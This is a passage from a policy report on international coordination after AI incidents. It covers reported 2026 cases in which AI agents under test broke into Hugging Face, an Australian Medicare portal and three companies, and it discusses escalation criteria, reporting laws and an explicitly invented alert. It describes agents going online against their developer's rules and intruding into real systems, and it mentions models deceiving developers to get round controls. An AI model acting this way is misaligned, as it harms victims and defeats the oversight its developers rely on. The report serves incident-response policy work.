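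OpenAI apologised and, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation. The investigation is a plausible explanation for the delay, but OpenAI had also been reluctant to discuss other cases. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that the company had declined to tell two members of the US Congress whether it knew of incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face.

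### Gemini and the three companies

Much less is known about the breaches by Google's model, although they happened first. In May the security company Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking skills when the model entered the protected systems of three real companies, which it treated as part of the exercise. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this only after an investigation by the Wall Street Journal. By then, Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

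Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's statement of 18 September. Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google, said "we ensured the three entities were made aware". Irregular also said that the affected parties had been notified. Neither said when, so the companies may have been told within hours or within months. Fischer and Presta say Google took nearly two months to tell the public, but May to 18 September is about four months. They may be counting from the day Google found out, a date it has not published.

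Google also said that the breaches did no damage and that the model stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies. Google said it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. These claims may all be true, but the only known investigators are the company that made the model and the company that ran the faulty test, and both have an interest in the findings.

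### What regulators did with the information

European officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the European Commission before going public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and went public the next day, so it must have told the Commission within about a day of the discovery.

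The Commission's AI Office, which oversees developers of the most capable models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying an earlier Euronews story, lists the subjects as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

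The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December, although many accounts call this an investigation, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Fischer and Presta. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January and could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the breaches, because it exempts research.

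The Commission has also received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that allegedly took control of a German website in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported this on 7 September, three days after the takeover became public. According to Fortune, the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether this notice came as quickly as the one about Hugging Face.

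California, where OpenAI is based, did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, told Mission Local that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold".

Hugging Face had already made its attack public when OpenAI notified Brussels, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, which Australia waited a month to hear about. The difference in speed is therefore weak evidence that developers talk to governments that have power over them. The early notice to Brussels doesn't seem to have produced much of a response. The officials quoted by Foo spoke of getting more information from the companies and perhaps following up formally, which is a regulator's work. GovAI adds that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other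 developers.

### What a response body could have changed

Nobody can rerun these breaches with another institution in place, so what follows depends on guesses about how people would have behaved.

A response body could have done little before anyone noticed the breaches. OpenAI did not know for up to 54 days that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and Services Australia learned of it only from OpenAI. A new international body, a cyber team or a foreign regulator would have had no more information than either of them. The same applies to the days in July when agents were inside Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI had not yet seen a connection. Better monitoring inside OpenAI might have shortened both delays.

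The alert of 5 July is a harder case because OpenAI's responders knew by then that agents had taken over a server. An authority with legal power over the company could have kept the tests paused until someone had worked out what the agents were doing. Of the three options, only linked national authorities would include a body with that power, and even Ortega's proposed regime would not have covered a model still in testing. A dedicated body or a cyber team would have needed OpenAI to volunteer the information, and a week earlier the company's on-call staff had seen no reason even to stop the test.

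The week from 13 to 20 July provides the strongest case for a coordination centre. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by unidentified agents, which belonged to OpenAI. With the name of the suspicious server and the details of the outside account from Hugging Face, a centre could have asked every frontier developer whether it recognised them. OpenAI could then have connected the attack to its agents days earlier.

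A cyber team would have been the natural body to ask, because a hacked company already has reasons to call it. A dedicated body might have had better contacts among the developers. Linked national authorities could also have passed on the question, but through at least one more office. Hugging Face would have gained little, because it had already shut the agents out. OpenAI would have gained more, since its agents were still breaking into new parts of its own systems on 19 July.

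OpenAI's account does not give the date when Hugging Face discovered the server name. If Hugging Face found it on 14 July, a centre could have saved most of a week, though a phone call to OpenAI could have done the same. If Hugging Face found it on 19 July, a centre would have saved about a day.

OpenAI could have found an address for Services Australia in August, but it waited at least 29 days before writing to Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation first. A better contact point would not have shortened that delay. A legal deadline would have been the surest remedy, but Australia could not easily impose one on a company in California, so this would have required an American authority with a duty to pass the warning abroad. If OpenAI's apology describes its motives accurately, a dedicated body that accepted incomplete reports without penalty might also have heard sooner.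 A cyber team could have accepted a report of the flaw in the portal on the same terms, and Services Australia could then have started fixing it in August. The flaw was still there in mid-September, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

Once OpenAI did write, a known contact point would have helped. Extending the cyber teams would have been the cheapest way to provide one. Someone on duty at Australia's national team could have read the message that night and phoned Services Australia. A dedicated body would probably have phoned the same people. But the unread email accounts for only about a day and a half of the 92 days.

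The wording of the email may have caused more delay. OpenAI described an intrusion but labelled it a vulnerability, which responders normally treat as less urgent, and the agency's staff began by checking whether the flaw was real. A form with fields for whether an agent had entered the system, when, and what it took would have made the urgency clearer. Any of the three options could supply such a form, but no international arrangement could supply an Australian government rule on when a security team must tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Supporters of linked national authorities are right that governments have to make such rules themselves.

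If Google or Irregular had told other developers about the Gemini breaches in May, those developers could have checked whether their own agents had reached real systems. OpenAI might then have searched its past runs sooner, and perhaps found the Medicare breach before August. A warning is less likely to have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, because OpenAI already had its own evidence in May that agents were getting online against its rules, and it kept running tests.

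A dedicated body with developers and testing companies among its members would be best suited to send this kind of warning. Cyber teams could also have sent one, but they mostly circulate reports of software flaws and might not have considered a badly designed test their responsibility. If Google had told national authorities, they could have warned the developers in their own countries. The developers could also have warned one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which already exists for sharing information.

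Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia seems to have lacked technical help. Hugging Face removed the agents itself and hired specialists, and Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre. They needed evidence from OpenAI more than extra staff. The Bolivian payroll firm would need both evidence and staff, and cyber teams are best placed to provide the staff. The 2026 cases provide little evidence of how well that would work, because the two victims whose response is public were large organisations with their own security teams.

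An independent inquiry would have come too late to shorten any of these delays, but it could have established when Google and the three companies each found out, and why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June. An authority with legal powers could demand this information, as the AI Office has begun to do, and could share it with Australia under linked procedures.

None of the options would necessarily have made Google tell the public sooner. Response teams depend on people trusting them with secrets, so a body that learned of the Gemini breaches in May might well have kept them confidential until the Wall Street Journal called.

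## Which incidents should be raised internationally

In 2026 OpenAI and Google largely decided for themselves which of their models' breaches to report, to whom and when. An international body would need a common rule. If the rule's threshold for reporting is too low, the body's few staff will spend their time on reports that no other country needs to act on, and may miss the urgent one. If it is too high, they will hear about an incident only after the damage has spread.

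Participants in The Future Society's London dialogue described a "moving boundary", in which the legal definition of an incident can cause a duty to report to leave out near misses or create too much noise. The recommendations from the dialogue would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses and early warnings. That would help a national regulator, but an international body must also decide whether a severe incident concerns other countries, because some are purely domestic. If an AI system wrecks one country's tax records and that country can find and fix the fault, other governments have little to do.

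### Eight questions and three outcomes

The most detailed rule so far comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues' *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and emergency rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear power, and kept eight. They argue that an incident needs international coordination when no single authority can see all of it, establish who is responsible and contain it.

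An assessor works through the questions in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response. "Alert" means they should share information or help a country that lacks the capacity to respond. "Discard" means the incident needs no international response, although a national authority may still need to act.

| Criterion | Question | If yes |
|---|---|---|
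| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Continue; otherwise discard |
| 2. Scope | Does a legal exclusion apply, such as military use? | Discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop its system? | Escalate |
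| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together |
| 5. Severity | Has harm in any recognised category reached level 4 or 5? | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Do countries need to work together to contain the incident or respond to its spread? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate |
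| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert; otherwise discard |

An assessor who is unsure whether AI played a part keeps the case open and looks for more evidence. Gomez and colleagues do not require anyone to establish whether the harm was intentional, because responders can rarely determine this in the first hours. This rule would help the payroll firm in Bolivia, whose staff could not tell whether they were dealing with a criminal or an unsupervised agent.

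The immediate triggers cover cases in which proving harm would take too long. For example, if a model guided someone through making a biological weapon, the developer might see only the conversation and the police might find only the laboratory.

The assessor looks for patterns by checking the past 30 days for incidents involving the same model or component, and the past 60 days for incidents involving similar uses or user groups. The assessor checks the past 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models, because such patterns take longer to notice.

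The severity scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with a separate score for each category of harm. Gomez and colleagues' flowchart escalates any incident at level 4 or above, but their summary also requires the incident to have spread across borders. Under the flowchart, an explosion at an AI-controlled chemical plant would go to the international body even if the country concerned needed no outside help. Requiring cross-border spread fits the body's purpose better.

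Harm can spread through a shared component. In July 2024, for example, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Harm can also spread when people copy a dangerous technique or when AI systems react to one another. The assessor escalates an incident if harm is still crossing borders and someone in another country has to act to contain it.

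But the assessor also escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, however slight the harm. Taken literally, this rule would cover a medical note-taking tool's mistakes as soon as one patient in Australia and another in New Zealand had false entries in their records. A minimum severity would exclude such cases.

The same step involves judging whether the affected country can cope, which nobody can do well in an emergency without information collected beforehand. In public health, 196 states report every year on their capacity to respond, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues want a similar self-assessment for AI.

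For permanent harm, the assessor considers in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. At each level, a number D expresses the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Gomez and colleagues put D into a formula for overall impairment:

I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

Here C is the baseline cost for each affected person or organisation, N is the number affected, and Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. If a breach costs 1,000 firms 10,000 dollars each and a fifth of the damage is permanent, the first term is 2 million dollars.

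Responders will rarely have these figures early on, so Gomez and colleagues tell them to act on the worst value of D consistent with the first reports. This caution is reasonable, but it could lower the threshold considerably. Nobody can reliably get back data that a thief has copied, so almost any data theft with victims abroad might qualify.

A near miss leads to an alert only if the averted harm would have reached level 4 and other developers' or countries' systems could plausibly fail in the same way.

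### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three ended in a discard.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users made sexual deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Cross-border harm |
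| Chatbot conversations contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Combined severity and cross-border spread |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with generative AI | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Combined severity |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
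| An agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later attacked a school | Discard | AI not a cause of the attack |

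They also varied the facts to see what would change the outcome. The ricin case would have escalated at once if an AI model had helped with the ricin, and the Moltbook case would have escalated if criminals had used the access tokens in its database to move money.

This was a paper exercise, and the people who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents and decided the results. No independent assessors repeated it, and nobody had agreed the right answers in advance, so the test cannot show how often the criteria give the wrong answer. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and they want exercises with officials and developers.

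The ten incidents also overlap, since the planted disinformation was part of the Russian influence campaign. More importantly, none of the ten set off an immediate trigger in the detailed results, although the espionage case did in the shorter write-up. The test therefore provides little evidence about stolen weights or a loss of control, for which early escalation matters most.

Some of the judgements are questionable. Under the framework's rule, uncertain cases stay open, but the ricin plot was discarded even though nobody knew whether AI had played a part in it. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding a "hold for investigation" status. They also judged that the developer of the agent that attacked the programmer could still intervene, although nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model.

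Finally, the test used prominent or difficult cases, so it cannot show whether the criteria would send an international body more incidents than it could handle. Applying the criteria to a few hundred random entries from the AI Incident Database would be a better check.

### What existing laws count as reportable

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, gives the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

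- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to its AI Office under a separate article.

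California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses both the cause of an incident and its results to decide what must be reported. As Gomez and colleagues summarise it, developers must report stolen weights or a loss of control if the event causes harm such as death or injury. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. They must report an incident that causes no harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically injured in the Hugging Face breach, which may be why California's emergency office said the breach fell below the threshold.

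New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording might have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

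Two older systems are useful comparisons. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require states to report every case of certain diseases. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, sets numerical thresholds for which failures must be reported.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Harm needed first? | Adds up related incidents? |
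|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any of four harmful outcomes | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | No working method |
| SB 53 | Stolen weights, loss of control or catastrophe with specified harm; deception of the developer | Yes, except for deception | No |
| International Health Regulations | Any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new human influenza | One case is enough | Not needed for listed diseases |
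| DORA | Disruption of a critical service that passes thresholds such as 100,000 clients, 10% of users, 24 hours, two EU countries or 100,000 euros | Yes, but at a fairly low level | Yes, over a rolling six months |

Gomez and colleagues identify four faults in the AI rules, one of which is waiting for confirmed harm. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer who sees someone steal a model's weights is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene. Under the health regulations, by contrast, a government must report even a single case of smallpox.

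The comparison has limits, because no test for "expert-level" help with a weapon is as clear as a laboratory test for smallpox. The theft of model weights is the best candidate for an always-notify list, because it is a definite event that a developer can observe.

Judging each incident separately also misses harm that builds up across many incidents. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", so a thousand small frauds with the same model would never count together as a catastrophe. DORA requires financial firms to count related incidents together. An AI developer could do this for its own models, but spotting the same behaviour in several companies' models would require someone with access to all their reports.

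Some thresholds are impractical to measure. A developer's engineer on a night shift cannot easily decide whether a chatbot has infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's figures are clear but very high. A breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, an example from Gomez and colleagues, would fall far short of them. DORA's figures are lower than California's and easier to check, because a bank knows how many clients lost service. They would need adapting for AI, because a developer may not know how many people use its customers' products, and 100,000 euros is trivial for the largest developers.

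The remaining fault is treating a continuing harm as a discrete event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Some of these conversations may make an illness worse, though the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused it. Such harm has no clear start or end, and it affects many countries continuously. Escalation becomes meaningless if this harm always counts as an international incident, but nobody will notice it getting worse if it is never counted.

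Gomez and colleagues propose adapting a method from banks, which expect some fraud and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would agree on common categories of harm, measure them continuously and report abnormal increases. A rise from 0.07% to 0.09% of users would mean about 160,000 more people a week. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Developers currently set their own, and a tolerance could make half a million troubled users seem acceptable because the number is stable.

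### The Grok deepfakes

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, makes images on request on the social network X. In January 2026 thousands of people, acting separately, used it to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour.

Gomez and colleagues judged that AI clearly caused the harm, that no exclusion applied, and that none of the immediate triggers was met. Because the images shared a root cause, the researchers assessed them as a group, and found harm to privacy and rights as well as toxic content. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, which was enough to establish cross-border harm and escalate the case. The images also could not be withdrawn from circulation, and this permanence would have supported escalation too.

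The severity score contributed less than it should have because the scale has no good measure of humiliation or distress and does not rate harm higher when the victims are children. Nearly 10% of the content that AI Forensics recovered showed minors in sexual activities. The detailed walk-through puts the combined harm at level 3, below the threshold, while another passage puts it at level 4 or 5.

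It is less clear what an international body would have done next. One business controlled both the image generator and the network that spread its output, so it could have stopped the main flow of images, and regulators were already at work. An international body could have helped regulators share evidence and make the same demands, but it could not have retrieved images that people had saved.

In the longer term, Europe changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from marketing AI systems meant for making such images, or systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lack reasonable safeguards.

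### The Hugging Face breach

Gomez and colleagues assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach in July, so the following application of their criteria is this report's own.

AI plainly caused the breach, but whether the breach is in scope is debatable. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test. An assessor who applied that exclusion would reject the case at the second question. However, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which arguably describes a test whose agents reached the live internet.

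The outcome then depends on whether the developer lacked a confirmed ability to stop its system. OpenAI halted the test, which suggests it had that ability. But it later found a related model still running, so the ability was arguably not confirmed.

The case for escalation is stronger on Hugging Face's evidence, and an assessor who had that evidence should have escalated the incident. For a week after shutting the agents out, the company did not know whose they were, so it could not confirm that anyone was able to stop them.

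If the assessor decided instead that OpenAI was in control, the remaining questions would probably lead to an alert. There is no public evidence of harm at level 4, and two American companies could contain the breach without help from another government. But the agents had got into a company that supplies models to much of the industry, so far worse harm was possible. Google's and Anthropic's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, so all three developers shared the weakness. The Commission has asked about harm to European organisations, and if any were confirmed, the alert would become an escalation.

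The Medicare breach shows a gap in the criteria. Australia needed a call from abroad more than anyone did in the Hugging Face case, but the breach would not escalate, because the agent had long since finished when OpenAI discovered it and Australia was the only country with confirmed harm. The case would lead to an alert only if the assessor thought that Australia had narrowly avoided something severe. Otherwise it would be discarded.

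The question about spread covers only how many countries suffer harm. It should also cover whether the victim and the developer are in different countries, because if they are, the victim's government cannot order the developer to help. Under the current criteria, the Bolivian payroll firm's case would qualify for escalation while the agent was in its network, since stopping the agent would require action in California. If the firm discovered the break-in a week after the agent had left, the case might not qualify.

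### The exclusion of military AI

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A system that also has civilian uses can still fall under the Act. Gomez and colleagues say they propose no exclusions of their own, so that every severe incident stays visible, but in their test they followed existing law and discarded the military case.

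That case concerned Lavender and The Gospel, systems that Israel's military reportedly used to identify people and choose targets in Gaza. Critics allege that the systems marked 37,000 targets, that people reviewed each for about 20 seconds, and that many civilians died. The military disputes this account. Gomez and colleagues estimated the severity at level 5, the highest of any incident in the set.

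There are practical reasons for excluding military incidents. Armed forces are unlikely to tell a civilian body how their weapons failed, and the body could not make them stop using a system. Governments might also refuse to join if membership exposed their military operations to outside scrutiny.

But excluding military incidents would hide faults that could affect civilians, as well as battlefield deaths. If an army and a hospital use versions of the same model, a fault may appear in the army's version first, and the hospital would get no warning. Chatham House also lists autonomous military systems among the emergencies for which governments need to prepare crisis procedures.

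An international body could leave military operations alone but still act when their effects reach civilian systems in other countries. Gomez and colleagues took a similar approach to the Russian influence campaign. One of its components was a military intelligence server, which would have been out of scope by itself, but they kept it in the assessment because its output reached civilian AI systems.

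For the rest, they suggest a "refer out" route, which would pass the most serious military cases to another institution and keep at least a record of them. Defence ministries would probably supply few details, but a record of the model involved and the suspected fault could still help responders recognise the same problem in a hospital.

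## What information such a body would need, and whether it would get it

A responder could connect a fault in an army's AI system with one in a hospital's booking system only if it knew that both run the same model. The hospital may not know which model it uses, because it bought a booking product whose maker chose the model and may have since switched to a newer version.

### What responders need, and who has it

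| Information | Stage and use | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Triage: match the report with others | The developer and the product's maker; often not the customer |
| Agent's identity, such as its run number, accounts and network addresses | Triage: find someone who can stop it | The developer or operator; the victim sees only the addresses and accounts |
| Affected systems | Containment: decide whom to phone | Each victim for its own machines; the agent's logs for everyone else's |
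| Containment already tried | Containment: avoid repeating what failed | Whoever tried it |
| Logs | Containment and repair: reconstruct what the agent did | The developer, operator or cloud company; the victim has its own |
| Reproducible behaviour | Repair: test whether a fix works | The developer, or outside testers with access to the model |
| Other deployments | Warning: find out who else is at risk | The developer, if it hosts the model; nobody, if the weights are open |

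The developer appears in most rows, while the victim of a break-in can usually describe its own machines and little else.

Logs are probably the most valuable information and the quickest to disappear. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants companies to record relevant information continuously because it is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time they notice an incident. Responders need the raw record of commands and connections, since the agent's own account of what it did is a poor substitute. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators.

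Those records also contain customers' conversations and the developer's methods, so few companies will hand over all of them. A response body could ask a narrower question, such as whether any of the developer's agents connected to a given address on given dates. The developer would search its own logs and return only the matching lines. Hugging Face needed little more than that to identify whose agents had broken in.

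Relying on developers for information doesn't work for open-weight models, because developers cannot see what happens on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that adapt a model and build products on it. But criminals running downloaded models will not report what they do. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that open-weight models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Responders to a real worm of this kind would have no developer's logs and would have to gather evidence from infected machines and decoys, as the Conficker group did.

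### An invented alert

The alert below is an illustration, and every detail in it is invented. It uses the case of the Bolivian payroll firm.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | TLP:AMBER; technical annex is TLP:RED |
| Sent | 14 March, 02:10 UTC, by the coordination centre to Bolivia's national response team |
| Status | Intrusion confirmed, extent unknown |
| Model | Unreleased test model, version 7b, from a developer in California |
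| Agent's identity | Run 4418; used the account "svc-backup" and two network addresses (attached) |
| Affected systems | File server at a payroll firm in La Paz; possibly a bank that it sends payments to |
| Behaviour | Searches files for passwords and logs in with them; not yet reproduced |
| Other deployments | Twelve other test runs, all paused; no customers |
| Containment tried | Developer stopped the run at 01:35; accounts that the agent created may still work |
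| Request | Phone the firm, cancel the listed passwords, keep all logs since 12 March |
| Not known | Whether the agent copied salary records |
| Next update | 06:00 UTC; duty officer's number attached |

The amber label lets the Bolivian team pass the alert to the payroll firm, which the stricter version of amber would have prevented. The annex is red because it explains how the agent got past the developer's restrictions, which the payroll firm doesn't need to know and other people could copy. Once the firm has cancelled the passwords, the centre could issue a green version that lists the two addresses, so other security teams can search for them.

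The alert doesn't require anyone to know why the agent misbehaved, so a developer could fill in most of its fields within an hour of stopping the agent. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026 objects to deadlines that implicitly assume a company has already found the root cause, because they produce unreliable reports. That is a fair objection to requiring an explanation within a day, but it doesn't apply to this alert.

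### What existing forms ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, comes closest to this list. A developer's first report should include the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and any material describing the model's part in the incident. It should also include what the developer has done in response and what it recommends that authorities do. An analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, including data on near misses, can follow. The developer notes any information it lacks, so it can report before it has finished investigating. For a responder, the code's main omissions are the agent's identity and the other places where the model is running.

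The American forms require much less information. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, California's SB 53 requires four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four. A developer could complete either form without naming the model version or the victim.

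The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is the only one of these meant for use across many countries. It draws on four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its media-based incident monitor, its portal on product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. These yielded 88 possible criteria, which the designers cut to 29 based on relevance, frequency, and feedback from officials and experts. The 29 criteria fall under eight dimensions and range from the economic context to the system's technical inputs and outputs. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the AI system's connection to the harm.

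Those fields suit comparisons across many incidents, such as counting how often hiring tools discriminate in ten countries, but they wouldn't show the team in La Paz which password to cancel. The framework also sets no deadline and creates no duty to report. The OECD hopes it will help governments identify dangerous systems early, and it might do so over months. In an emergency, it would be more useful as the final record, completed from the alerts once the incident is over.

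It could also give national systems a shared vocabulary. The Commission aims to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. If the EU and Australia defined "severe" the same way, their officials would spend less time interpreting each other's reports.

### Deadlines, and whether reports can cross borders

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts by AI agents, as Fischer and Presta note, so the American reporting deadlines come from state laws. New York and Illinois have similar laws, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027.

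| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Passing reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Allowed to foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |
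| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities | As above |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | Not mentioned; the law names only state bodies and the federal government |
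| RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, as in California | Allowed to "other governmental entities", with no mention of foreign ones |

The duty for high-risk systems matters less for now. Latvia's central bank says recent amendments delay the rules for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

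The start of a reporting period can matter as much as its length. Under the European code, the period starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and in California when it discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that wanted to finish its own investigation before reporting, as OpenAI did before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, would miss New York's deadline if the event qualified.

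Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries only if they have an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. A country such as Bolivia would therefore need to sign one before an emergency. The provision would not obviously cover an international response body, which isn't a foreign country's regulator. The article also preserves authorities' existing rights to issue warnings, including across borders, so they could probably still send an alert that contains no trade secrets.

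California's authorities may send a report to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. A warning to another country would therefore have to go through the federal government, and SB 53 cannot require federal officials to pass it on. New York's office has more freedom because it may consider the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities", a phrase that might cover a foreign response team. New York also requires large developers to name three contacts for questions from government, which would be useful to an international body that needed answers outside office hours.

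None of these reporting duties requires a developer to tell the victim. Unless they change, the American state that knows about the intruder at the payroll firm may have no duty to tell anyone in Bolivia.

### What developers tell one another

Developers can also warn each other without involving a government. The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director listed them in testimony to the US Congress in June (Meserole (2026)). The Forum announced an agreement to share information on 28 March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. It covers three kinds of information:

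- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats to models, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate one
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking skills or the ability to act autonomously

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or prepare response plans. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and used some of this material to develop guidance on cyber and biological risks. The Forum says that this led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures or examples that outsiders could check. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier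 said that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear.

The agreement fits a control incident poorly. An agent that breaks into a payroll firm doesn't threaten a model and may not have exploited a flaw in one. A developer could report the break-in under the heading of autonomy, but the Forum's list of permitted uses for shared information doesn't include warning a third party. If one member learned through the Forum that another member's agents were inside a Bolivian network, it is unclear whether it could tell Bolivia.

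All other developers, including xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese companies, are outside the agreement, as are governments and victims. The Forum plans a pilot with other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share with governments, but at the NIST workshop it stressed that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

A newer scheme would gather information from the victims' side. The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the alliance would analyse them, notify those affected and publish defensive advice. Hugging Face and CrowdStrike helped to draft the proposal. The alliance had more than 120 members by then, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*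 (2026).

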